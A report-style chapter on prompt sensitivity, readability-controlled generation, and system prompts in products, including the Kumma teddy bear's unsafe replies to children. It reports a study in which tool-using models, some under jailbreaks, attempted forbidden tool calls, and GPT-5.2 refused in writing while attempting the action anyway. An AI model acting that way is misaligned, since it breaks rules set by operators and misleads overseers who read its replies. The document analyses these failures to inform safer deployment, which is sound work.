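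*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the prompt "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." Each model described 30 creatures with this prompt and ten with each of five rewordings. Three LLM judges counted how many of ten features, such as the senses or the way of moving, differed in kind from those of Earth animals.

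The table shows how the models' scores under each rewording differed from those under the original prompt, on the 0-to-10 scale. The third column shows the size of the difference, regardless of whether a score went up or down.

| Main change in the prompt | Average change | Average size of change | Models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Picture an organism" | +2.4 | 2.4 | 10 of 10 |
| "a living being that evolved" | +1.4 | 1.4 | 10 of 10 |
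| "what it looks like and how it lives" | +0.4 | 1.0 | 5 of 10 |
| "Envision a creature" | +0.2 | 0.7 | 6 of 10 |
| "Describe, in detail, a creature" | +0.2 | 0.5 | 5 of 10 |

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen conclude that nobody should compare scores from different wordings, and they acknowledge that, with ten outputs per model, some of the differences could be due to chance. Judging by the spread of the outputs under the original prompt, the third column would be about 0.5 even if the wording had no effect. The result for the last rewording in the table is therefore indistinguishable from chance.

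The two largest shifts came from prompts that replaced "creature" with "organism" or "living being". Those words also cover plants and microbes, which have no head or legs, so a less animal-like description is reasonable. Much of the apparent sensitivity in this test may therefore be models responding correctly to a slightly different request. But that doesn't explain why the average for Mistral Large 4 rose from 5.2 to 8.0, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 3.1 to 2.1, when the prompt asked what the creature looks like and how it lives.

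Anyone who tests an audience instruction is likely to face the same difficulty. A model may treat "child", "pupil" and "young reader" differently even though they look interchangeable, for example by associating "pupil" with textbooks and "child" with picture books.

The dog-and-watercolour questions fall between these two kinds of task, since the models answered most of them in free text but only their choice counted. Li and colleagues ran each of the 262 accepted rewrites four times on four models. They compared how often the models prioritised a person or animal that was in little danger.

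| Model | Original | Rewritten | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of the shifts is statistically reliable. For Jev, which picks from a list of options instead of writing text, the interval is so wide that the test could have missed a considerable effect. Li and colleagues say that the result doesn't extend to arbitrary rewording.

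Most businesses also need a different test from the study's. The study gave each of its 262 questions its own rewrite, so the effect of any quirk in phrasing would largely average out. A publisher applies one prompt to thousands of texts, so a quirk in that prompt affects them all. The publisher therefore needs to test a few wordings, each on many texts.

### Two proposed explanations

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause in the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes from the prompt. Two wordings of a request produce two hidden states, and Δh stands for the difference between them. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, then gives an approximate limit:

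|difference in log probability of the next token| ≤ (length of the gradient) × (length of Δh)

The gradient measures how much the log probability changes when the hidden state changes slightly. If the gradient's length were 0.02 (an invented value) and the length of Δh were 70, the limit on the change in log probability would be 1.4. Since e to the power of 1.4 is about 4, a token with a probability of 20% under one wording could have a probability anywhere from 5% to 81% under the other.

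Liu and Chu found a value of about 70 in the last layers of Llama 3.2 3B for two equivalent prompts that had started out almost identical. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same kind of object mostly moved closer together from layer to layer, except during a stage at the end. They conclude that language models don't group paraphrases together, so nothing forces a model to give paraphrases the same next token.

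The argument has weak points. A high limit on the difference doesn't mean the difference is large, and the straight-line approximation is reliable only if Δh is small. The comparison with the image classifier is also flawed, because Liu and Chu scaled its vectors to length 1, so they could never be more than 2 apart, while a distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. The hidden states of language models usually get longer in later layers, which would increase the distance even if the two prompts stayed equally similar.

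Their ranking of prompt changes is more useful. On a set of open-ended instructions, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Liu and Chu suggest that a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. For example, "helmet" may be one token and "hlemet" three. The ranking fits the losses in *Brittlebench*, but Liu and Chu tested only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and measured only the next token.

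Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at combinations of words instead. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word has that meaning alone, so the pair has an effect of its own, which they call an interaction. To calculate it, software hides words from the model and records how the score of the correct answer changes:

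interaction = score with both words − score with only "green" − score with only "hand" + score with neither

With invented scores of 3.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, the interaction is 3.0 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.2. The same pattern of adding and subtracting gives the interaction for larger groups of words.

The team calculated the interactions in multiple-choice questions under pairs of equivalent prompt templates, which might differ only in writing "Answers" or "ANSWERS". They called an interaction unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. When the model's answer changed, about half of the important interactions had changed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions were unstable. If that reflects how the model works, it can be quite unstable even when it answers correctly, and the instability might show up in a longer text. But the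 interactions are defined so that they add up to the model's score, whatever the model does internally. They describe how it responds to questions with missing words, which may differ from how it processes complete questions.

In 50 open models, four factors were associated with lower sensitivity: further training on instructions, larger size, an architecture that uses all its parameters for every token, and solved examples in the prompt. All four mainly stabilised interactions between small numbers of words, which were already the most stable.

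Adding examples is the only one of these factors that a prompt writer controls, and it doesn't reliably help. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, adding examples reduced the loss from typos from 7.5 to 6.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B but increased it from 7.5 to 18.3 points for Qwen3 32B. A publisher that pastes sample texts into its prompt should include them when it runs the paraphrase test.

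## Enforcing a limit by checking, retrying or training

Even with a well-tested prompt, a publisher may find that only one text in five comes out at the right reading level. Besides rewriting the prompt, it can generate several versions and keep one that passes a check, send each failed version back to the model with feedback, or train a model on texts at the right level. All three methods depend on some measure of reading level, and a model can produce text that meets the measure but doesn't help the reader.

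### Five attempts at one in five

If each attempt independently passes with probability 0.2, five attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so at least one passes with probability 0.67. At one cent per attempt, generating all five costs five cents per text, or about 7.4 cents per success. Stopping at the first pass reduces the average to 3.4 attempts per text and the cost per success to five cents. A 95% chance of at least one pass would take up to 14 attempts.

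Real attempts aren't independent, because they share a source text, and some texts are much harder to simplify than others. If half of the texts pass 40% of the time and the other half never pass, the average pass rate is still 0.2, but at least one of five attempts succeeds for only 46% of the texts. The attempts also share a model and a prompt, so a habit such as writing long sentences tends to recur. In a retry loop, the prompt usually includes the failed draft, and the model may keep most of it.

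*HIT-YOU at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Shimada, Bian and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that show the effect. GPT-5, since superseded, simplified English texts to a target CEFR level. If an automatic classifier rated the result too hard or too easy, the software gave the model that feedback and prompted it again.

| Attempt | Texts still to pass | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 129 | 64.5% |
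| 2 | 71 | 31 | 44% |
| 3 | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| 4 | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| 5 | 19 | 2 | 11% |

The other 17 texts never passed. If each attempt had an independent 64.5% chance of passing, only about one text would have failed all five. Of the 54 texts that passed on a retry, 45 did so within the first two retries, so it may be cheaper to stop there and give the rest to an editor.

### The TSAR 2025 competition

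Shimada and colleagues built this loop for a competition at TSAR 2025, a workshop on text simplification. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 entries from 20 teams. The source texts were reading passages at B2 or C1 from the British Council's website for learners of English. Each system had to rewrite every passage at both A2 and B1, for a total of 200 outputs per entry.

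Half of the score depended on how closely the outputs matched the target CEFR level. A classifier estimated each output's level, and the organizers computed the root mean square error (RMSE), in which a miss by one level counts as 1 and larger misses weigh more. A third depended on similarity in meaning to a version written by an English teacher, and a sixth on similarity in meaning to the source. The organizers measured both similarities with MeaningBERT, a model trained on human ratings of how well simplified sentences keep their meaning.

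A system needs to do well on both similarity to the source and reading level. One entry that mainly replaced single words had the highest similarity, 0.979, but its RMSE for reading level was 1.153, so its texts were typically more than one level off target.

The best systems generated many candidates and selected one. The winning team, EhiMeNLP, used six models and four kinds of prompt to produce up to 120 candidates per text, and chose among them by level and meaning. Its RMSE was 0.000, meaning the classifier placed all 200 outputs at the requested level. *UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the runner-up, which also scored 0.000. That system filtered its candidates by level and kept the one most similar to the others on average. This method tends to exclude a version with an odd omission or invention, but not a mistake that most candidates share.

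Shimada and colleagues came third. They generated 48 candidates per text by sampling four times from each combination of four models and three kinds of prompt. They used the classifier to remove candidates at the wrong level, and an LLM judge to choose the remaining one closest in meaning to the source. The numbers of calls are estimates from the descriptions of the methods.

| Method | Model calls per text | RMSE | Similarity to source |
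|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one attempt | 1 | 0.620 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5, retry loop | fewer than 2 | 0.245 | 0.822 |
| 48 candidates, GPT-5 as judge | about 65 | 0.158 | 0.852 |

The retry loop achieved most of the improvement in level with a small fraction of the computation, but it lost some meaning. For texts that needed retries, similarity to the source fell from 0.85 to 0.79. The feedback included an instruction to preserve the meaning, but the stopping rule depended only on the level. Selection avoided this loss because the judge compared meaning after the level check.

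Longer instructions weren't a substitute for either method. In *HULAT-UC3M at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, Sanchez-Gomez, Moreno and colleagues (2025) used single prompts with a small open model, Llama 3 8B. A prompt with short descriptions of the three easiest levels outperformed one with detailed descriptions and examples of all six (RMSE 0.608 against 0.682). The team came 14th, and its most common error in trials was producing a B1 text when the prompt asked for A2.

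### How far to trust a level classifier

The organizers scored the entries with a classifier that they had already given to the teams. A team could therefore discard every candidate that would have lowered its score, and a perfect score mainly shows that the team generated enough candidates.

The classifier combines three models and takes the label from the most confident one. On test texts from the same collections as some of its training data, its label was within one level of the correct one 99% of the time. Its average F1 score was 0.89, where 1 means it found every text at a level and gave no other texts that label. But its F1 score at A1 was 0.00, so it identified no beginner's texts correctly. One of the three models scored 0.80 at that level, but apparently the others were more confident. The competition didn't use A1 as a target, but a publisher that did couldn't use this classifier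 to check its texts.

The classifier's verdicts on the teachers' simplifications had an RMSE of about 0.6. If every disagreement was by one level, the classifier disagreed with the teachers on roughly 36% of the texts. GPT-5 did about as well as the teachers with a single attempt. Either the teachers often missed the level or the classifier often misjudged it, and the competition's results can't show which. Systems that scored 0.000 may meet learners' needs no better than the teachers did.

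Formatting also changes the result. When Shimada and colleagues removed the line breaks from their GPT-5-judged outputs, the RMSE rose from 0.1225 to 0.2550, although every word stayed the same. With 200 outputs, that is equivalent to an increase from 3 to 13 texts one level off. A system that selects or retries often enough can exploit such quirks without anyone planning it.

A text can score high on similarity to its source and still change the meaning. Sanchez-Gomez and colleagues also tried a very small model, Ettin, with the detailed prompt. This had the highest BERTScore similarity to the source of their four set-ups, but it turned a passage about NASA tracking asteroids into one about a new space telescope. Alva-Manchego and colleagues had no time or money for experts to review the competition's outputs. A publisher that selects texts with one classifier should evaluate them with a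 different measure and ask some of the intended readers to try them.

### A loop in which code makes the decisions

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, describe a retry loop for English reading passages. The language model only writes and edits, and ordinary code makes every decision:

1. The code computes a passage's school grade as the average of four readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, and compares it with a target band.
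2. If the grade is outside the band, the code chooses an edit: replace words, change the sentence structure, or both, depending on where the mismatch lies.
3. The model makes that edit without rewriting the whole passage.
4. The code checks that enough of the source's names, numbers and keywords remain. It accepts the edit if the grade is now in the band or closer to its centre, and otherwise discards it and tries another kind.
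5. The loop stops at a hit or after five rounds, and the software stores the scores and edits so that someone can later see why it accepted a text.

For example, if the band is grades 8 to 10 and a passage scores 12, the code would accept an edit that lowers the score to 10.5. A second edit that lowers it to 9.8 would end the loop.

| Model | Hits, one prompt | Hits, loop | Edit rounds | Tokens per accepted text |
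|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 92.5% | 1.78 | 19,605 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21.1% | 98.8% | 1.74 | 15,949 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | not tested | | |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | not tested | 95.0% | 1.68 | 8,754 |

The gain is large, but the two columns of hits come from different tasks. With one prompt, each model wrote 38 passages from scratch. In the loop, each model edited 80 existing passages, some of which may already have been close to their band.

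The errors with one prompt were also consistent, with passages about two to three grades too easy at the two easiest levels and roughly 5 to 12 grades too hard at the three hardest. Asking for a different level can partly correct a known bias like this. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of adjustment for length, requesting 420 words at the easiest level to get 300, but not for difficulty. They conclude that the task needs feedback rather than a better prompt, but adjusting the requested level might have closed part of the gap with almost no extra work.

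The easiest band covers grades 6 to 8, so the results provide little evidence about primary-school texts. Control was already weaker in this band, where edited passages averaged 0.7 to 1.0 grades above the centre, close to the upper edge.

Zhou and colleagues call the hit rates "close to tautological" as evidence about difficulty, because the loop edits each passage until the formulas give the right number. Nobody read the passages to judge whether they had become easier. The retry loop for Spanish translations that produced the magical magnets had the same problem, but that loop had no check on content.

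The content check here is an improvement, but it is loose. It weights names at 45%, numbers at 35% and keywords at 20%, and most edits need a total of 0.72. A text that keeps every name and keyword but loses four out of five numbers scores 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.20 = 0.72, which just passes. Accepted texts averaged 0.92 to 0.93, so such losses were probably rare, but a medicine leaflet should not lose even one dose. A publisher should require each essential number separately instead of averaging it with the rest.

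Like the word search in the quit-smoking audit, the check does not test what a sentence asserts, so the pharmacy leaflet's penicillin warning would pass even if the words "do not" were missing.

### Training on texts at the wanted level

A publisher that uses a retry loop has to make corrections on every text. Training requires most of the work up front, to prepare examples and adjust the model, but each later text may then need only one attempt.

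In *ReadCtrl*, an early example of this approach, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained the small open model Mistral 7B to follow requests for a numerical reading grade. On simplified Wikipedia sentences that it hadn't seen in training, its outputs missed the requested grade by an average of 2.09, compared with 2.69 for GPT-4. Human evaluators preferred it to GPT-4 in 52.1% of comparisons according to the abstract, but in 49.4% according to the results section.

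Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom AI*, fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o mini model for each of six levels, from grades 1 and 2 to adults. No available model could reliably write training answers at every level, so they had Llama 3.1 70B answer questions from 54 school subjects under 54 prompts, which combined six audiences with nine limits on sentence length. Software then sorted the answers by the level they actually reached, regardless of the audience named in the prompt. This produced 1,287,149 pairs of questions and answers, of which only 71,524 were for grades 1 and 2.

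The table shows how often answers reached the intended level, averaged over the four collections of questions in the test.

| Intended reader | GPT-4o mini, prompt | GPT-4o mini, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–2 | 2.1% | 59.3% |
| Grades 3–4 | 9.7% | 71.2% |
| Grades 5–6 | 34.2% | 61.0% |
| Grades 7–9 | 54.8% | 63.3% |
| Grades 10–12 | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Adults | 19.3% | 54.2% |

The average gain was 35.64 percentage points, with the largest gains for grades 3 and 4 (61.5 points) and grades 1 and 2 (57.2 points). Prompting a larger model didn't help with grades 1 and 2, a level GPT-4o reached in only 1.6% of cases. About four in ten of the trained model's answers still missed their level, so they still need checking, but the trained model needs far fewer retries. If attempts were independent, at least one of two attempts by the trained model would succeed 83% of the time for grades 1 and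 2, compared with about 10% for five attempts by the prompted model.

The same software sorted the training data and scored the results. It combines seven readability formulas in three groups, and when the formulas in a group disagree, it uses the lowest grade for that group, which biases it towards rating texts as easy. The trained models also moved towards the right levels on an eighth formula that the sorting hadn't used, but that formula too measures only word and sentence length.

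The human ratings are better evidence, though none of the 208 raters was a child and most were university students. One group ranked six answers to the same question by difficulty, and their ranking agreed well with the intended order (rank correlation 0.76). Raters also judged whether pupils at the intended level could understand an answer, and gave lower marks to answers meant for the youngest pupils. One rater gave the lowest mark to an explanation of a networking term because "lower elementary students will struggle with the concept itself", however clear the wording was. Raters gave higher marks when the questions came from school material.

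Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve this problem. Their training rewards short words and sentences, so the model learns to use them even when explaining an idea that a seven-year-old has no use for. A school still has to choose questions that suit the child.

### Training a model to ignore rewording

Training can also aim to reduce prompt sensitivity. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) trained four models on several equivalent wordings of each task and tested them on 11 collections of unseen tasks.

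Each wording produces its own gradient, a proposed change to every parameter. For 57% of the parameters in one model, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions. Suppose three wordings give changes of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4 for one parameter. The usual average is +0.03, so the parameter barely changes. Sadrieh's method drops the smallest fifth of the changes from each wording, picks the direction with the larger total (here, plus) and averages only the changes in that direction, which gives +0.25.

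This training nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question on the two smallest models, which have at most 1.2 billion parameters. The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters, where Sadrieh trained only small added components to save computation. In one of six examples that Sadrieh inspected, the trained model gave the same wrong answer under every wording.

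Such training might also make a model less responsive to changes that the writer intends. "Write for a child aged eight" and "Write for a child aged twelve" differ by one word, while two equivalent prompts can differ in nearly every word. A model that has learned to disregard wording could disregard the age too. But the training data also contained different questions with different answers, so a model that ignored meaningful words would have done badly. Sadrieh's tests can't show whether this happens, because they compare equivalent prompts and mostly involve short answers.

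Training data could include contrasting examples as a safeguard, such as the same request for readers aged eight and twelve, each with a suitable text. A related method in Sadrieh's comparison, which contrasts questions that have different answers, rarely did better than mixing many wordings into the training data. The comparison did not apply this method to audience instructions.

A developer can check whether training has blunted a model's response to the reader's age by running a paraphrase test before and after training, with several wordings for each age. Suppose that before training, rewording the request for an eight-year-old reader shifts the average sentence length by 1.5 words, and changing the reader's age to twelve shifts it by four. If training reduces the first shift to 0.5 words and leaves the second at four, it has worked as intended. If the second shift also falls, to one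 word, the model has become worse at adapting to the reader.

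## Relying on a system prompt in a commercial product

In a commercial product, a single audience instruction has to work in thousands of conversations that nobody is watching, whereas in an experiment somebody chooses the inputs and scores the results. For example, the publisher of a children's encyclopedia might add a chat assistant and write "All readers are between seven and nine" in its system prompt. The publisher can't control what users ask or how long they keep talking, and the supplier may replace the model.

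### What the instruction competes with

If a publisher's system prompt says "All readers are between seven and nine" and a teacher types "I'm 35, give me the full version", the model has to choose which to follow. The system prompt should take priority, but it doesn't cover readers outside that age range. The publisher could make it clearer by adding "Write for this age even if a user claims to be older or asks for more detail."

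Other rules in the same prompt also compete with the audience instruction. Commercial system prompts often contain rules about tone, product names, links and complaints. If a model follows each of 20 rules in 98% of its replies, and the failures are independent, it follows all 20 in only 67% of them. Some rules can also conflict, such as "answer every part of the question" and "write no more than three sentences".

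In a long conversation, the instruction becomes a small part of the text the model conditions on. After an hour's conversation of 10,000 words, a 100-word system prompt makes up about 1% of the text. Much of the rest is the model's own earlier replies, which act as examples of how to continue. One reply that is too difficult or on an unsuitable subject therefore makes another more likely.

OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in August 2025, when it wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a toy safety report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, quotes this statement (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The statement concerns safety training, but a system prompt is also at a disadvantage in a long interaction because it is far from the end of the text.

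A product can limit the problem by keeping only the last few messages, as long as the software resends the system prompt every time. Miko 3, one of the toys in the PIRG report, normally kept nothing between prompts. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and then immediately asked what it was, the toy couldn't answer. Keeping so little makes conversation worse, but it also makes gradual drift unlikely. A milder measure is to repeat the audience instruction every few messages, though the publisher would have to test whether this works with its model.

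### Three endings for one system prompt

A few sentences in a system prompt can change what a model does as well as how it writes. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this in *Mind the GAP* (February 2026) on six models that could call software tools, for example to search a database or export a file. The models worked in invented settings such as a pharmaceutical company, a school and a law firm. Users asked for things that the setting's rules prohibited, such as patients' records. Some requests used jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get a model to break its rules, and others were direct.

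All three system prompts described the model's role and tools, and the neutral version contained nothing else. The cautious version added a paragraph that began "Before calling any tool, verify that the requested action is authorized". The third version encouraged tool use, with sentences like "Call tools proactively". The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

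| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Tool use encouraged | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

Newer models have since replaced several of these models. The three prompts asked for different things, so the differences mostly reflect steering rather than prompt sensitivity. But an operator could easily make such a change without thinking about safety. One who adds "use all available tools" to get more complete answers has no reason to expect more forbidden searches.

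Cartagena and Teixeira conclude from the ranges that Claude's safe behaviour comes largely from training, while much of GPT-5.2's depends on the prompt. The ranges are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because Claude called no tool in 74% of its conversations with the neutral prompt, and a model that calls no tools can't make a forbidden call. Among conversations with at least one tool call, the six models were safe in only 11% to 24% of cases. Cartagena and Teixeira themselves say that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools.

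The range also looks small because Claude was already close to 100%. Between each model's worst and best prompts, the share of unsafe conversations fell from 26% to 5% for Claude, about a fifth of the higher figure, and from 84% to 27% for GPT-5.2, about a third. By that measure, the choice of prompt mattered more for Claude. An operator of either model would have good reason to use the cautious version.

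### Behaviour from the prompt and behaviour from training

Distinguishing between the two sources of behaviour is still useful, and an operator can test which one is responsible by removing the instruction. The following results for the encyclopedia's assistant are invented.

| Share of replies that | With the instruction | Without it | With it, but the user objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| average under 12 words per sentence | 90% | 15% | 45% |
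| decline to explain how to make a weapon | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The short sentences depend on an instruction in the prompt. They almost disappear if someone deletes it, and a user who objects can undo more than half of its effect. The refusals come from training, so an editing mistake in the prompt would hardly affect them.

Almost everything an audience instruction asks for is of the first kind. Developers train general-purpose models mainly for adults, so a model that discusses sex or alcohol with someone who asks about them may be doing what its developer intended. A product for children needs stricter limits, and the operator has to supply them. OpenAI told PIRG that it doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, yet toy companies were building products for much younger children on them.

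### When the model is replaced

Training determines the behaviour of only one version of a model. Suppliers release new versions and eventually withdraw old ones, and a prompt written for one version may not suit the next. FoloToy's *Change System Prompt*, a help page from a toy maker in Singapore, warns that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 respond differently to system and user messages, so customers have to observe the results and adjust their prompts.

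The same prompt can have opposite effects on different models. In the tool-use experiment, encouraging tool use made the other five models less safe but raised DeepSeek's share of safe conversations from 21% to 50%. This was because DeepSeek made about half as many tool calls per conversation, not because its judgement improved. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain why it made fewer calls when the prompt encouraged more. An operator who had tested the prompt only on DeepSeek would have badly misjudged its effect on GPT-5.2.

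Prompts that correct for an old model's habits can also cause errors with a new one. Zhou and colleagues requested 420 words to get passages of 300. A new model that counts accurately would return 420. A prompt that asks for second-grade text because the old model always wrote above the requested level could likewise produce text that is too childish.

Some suppliers let customers choose a snapshot, a version of a model that the supplier doesn't update. Bove, Di Cataldo and Maestroni, in *Evaluating the Effect of Prompt Language on LLM-based Translation*, used a GPT-5.1 snapshot so that an update couldn't affect their comparison. A business can do the same, then test the next version and choose when to switch, unless the supplier withdraws the snapshot or cuts off access first.

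### The Kumma teddy bear

FoloToy also makes Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a microphone and a speaker, which sends what a child says to a language model and reads the reply aloud. After the US PIRG Education Fund published its report on 13 November 2025, Kumma became the best-known case of a children's product whose limits failed.

Murray and colleagues bought four AI toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth couldn't stay connected to the internet. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Kumma, one of the toys, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and its owner could select other models on a website.

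In short exchanges on mature topics, all three toys tended to avoid the question or refer the user to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. Kumma also told users where to find dangerous objects in the home. In longer conversations, its replies became sexually explicit and raised subjects the researchers hadn't mentioned. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the model of the same name, kept to its limits better.

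The test shows that these failures could happen but not how often. Murray and colleagues call the replies a sample, since the toys didn't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers also raised sexual topics more persistently in the longer conversations, so length may not be the only cause. They thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. But a toy maker has to plan for unlikely questions, because many children will talk to the toy for many hours.

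It isn't clear what instructions the tested bear was using. FoloToy publishes prompts for a version of its server that customers can run themselves, which give some idea of the company's approach. The default system prompt asks for short sentences, simple words and follow-up questions, and tells the model not to try to end the chat. It doesn't mention children. A sample prompt in FoloToy's *Role Configuration* asks the model to play a child's companion and give "interesting and innovative answers" in language that five-year-olds can easily understand. Neither prompt rules out any subject.

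In the published set-up, the server also sends the companion prompt as if the user had written it, so the words about five-year-olds have lower priority than the system prompt.

It is unclear from Kumma's replies whether the bear used these prompts. Many replies ended with a question to the child, in line with both prompts, but several contained numbered points, which the default system prompt prohibits. Either the bear had other instructions, or the model didn't follow that rule.

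If the bear had similar instructions, it may have followed the one about audience quite well. One of its replies about a dangerous activity, generated by a model from the French company Mistral, had a friendly tone, short sentences and a comparison drawn from a birthday party. "Use language that a five-year-old can understand" controls the wording, and a model can obey it while explaining something that no five-year-old should hear. A prompt for children needs separate limits on subjects and instructions for what the model should do when a child keeps asking.

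### What OpenAI and the maker did

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. OpenAI told Fox Business that its policies prohibit any use of its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old" (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and begun a company-wide safety audit, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*.

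The bear was back on sale by 27 November, two weeks after the report, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). FoloToy described the audit as a full week of review and testing. Landymore found in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that owners could now choose GPT-5.1, so OpenAI had apparently lifted the suspension, though neither company confirmed this.

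PIRG retested Kumma in December and found that it no longer gave the replies about matches and sexual practices, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* quotes PIRG calling the bear "better behaved". The company says it tightened its rules on content and topics and now enforces them through cloud software that owners can't change.

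FoloToy appears to have introduced the new rules and the newer model at about the same time, so we can't tell from the retest how much each contributed. If GPT-5.1 was responsible for most of the improvement, an owner who selects a different model could lose it.

Two American states have passed temporary bans on selling chatbot toys, however good the toys' system prompts are. A California State Assembly committee paper cited toys that had given explicit sexual advice and tips on finding knives and matches. On 10 September 2026, the state's governor approved a ban on making or selling toys that contain companion chatbots, which runs until 2031. The text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product for children under 16, so the ban wouldn't cover the encyclopedia's website. New York followed in November with a five-year ban that starts at the end of February 2027.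 *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (Cluley, 2026) reports penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

### Checks around the prompt

A business can notice failures earlier and stop some from reaching users, though it can't make a model follow a prompt every time. The easiest measure is to number every version of the prompt and store it with the model snapshot, temperature, glossary and filter settings. If the business changes one of these at a time, it can tell which change caused a problem.

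Translating a system prompt for a new market also counts as a change. Bove and colleagues wrote equivalent prompts in English and in the target language for translations between Spanish and Italian. In 420 judgements, evaluators preferred the translation from the target-language prompt 198 times, preferred the one from the English prompt 124 times, and had no preference 98 times. Lai and Li had found no significant difference between prompt languages in a smaller experiment with GPT-5.2, so the effect may depend on the model or the texts.

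The next measure is a fixed set of test conversations that the business reruns after every change, including a change of model. For the encyclopedia, it might include:

- ordinary questions about volcanoes or the heart
- questions on subjects the assistant should decline
- users who claim to be adults or tell it to ignore its instructions
- scripted conversations of 60 messages, with the same question near the start and at the end

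Each needs several runs, for the same reason as in a paraphrase test. Scoring should cover required facts as well as reading level and unsuitable content.

A test that finds no failures can still miss a failure rate that matters at scale. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent conversations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 conversations without a failure only make a rate above 1% unlikely. At 10,000 conversations a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 100 failures daily. To make a rate above one in 10,000 equally unlikely, the publisher would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. It should also add each failure that users find to the test set and keep some conversations out of the set it uses to adjust the prompt, because a prompt repeatedly adjusted to the same conversations will eventually work better on them than on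 new ones.

An output filter checks each reply before the user receives it. It can be a word list, a classifier or a second language model, and it can trigger a retry loop or substitute a standard answer. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is unsuitable, and the filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 2% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it would let through five of the 100 unsuitable ones and block 1,998 good ones. A toy maker may accept losing that many good replies. An encyclopedia that can't answer questions about reproduction or war would lose part of its purpose, so its filter needs more careful limits.

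Cartagena and Teixeira tested a comparable barrier for actions. Their software blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. With the neutral prompt, the software reduced the share of conversations with private data in the reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models didn't attempt detectably fewer forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a drop of less than about ten points. Such a filter protects users only while it is running, because the model behind it behaves as before.

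Logs should record the prompt version, the model and every tool call, as well as the text. In the tool-use experiment, the text alone often made an attempt at a forbidden action look like a successful refusal. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its written reply in 266 conversations but attempted the forbidden action in 211 of them. Even with the cautious prompt, the six models together produced 219 such cases.

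The Kumma case shows why the log should include the model's name. Landymore writes that the bear gave directions to knives, pills and matches when it ran on the Mistral model, while Murray and colleagues write that it did so with GPT-4o, its default. To fix such a fault, a maker has to know which model was running. But logs of children's conversations are sensitive. PIRG warns that criminals can use recordings to imitate a child's voice, so a maker should store text instead of sound where it can and delete it after a set period.

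People also have to read some of the output. If five unsuitable replies in 100,000 get past the filter, a reviewer who reads 200 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Reviewers will find more by reading complaints, very long conversations and replies the filter blocked. If many people will rely on a text, such as a medicine leaflet, the publisher should have someone check all of it before release.

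### A legal duty to use a human reviewer

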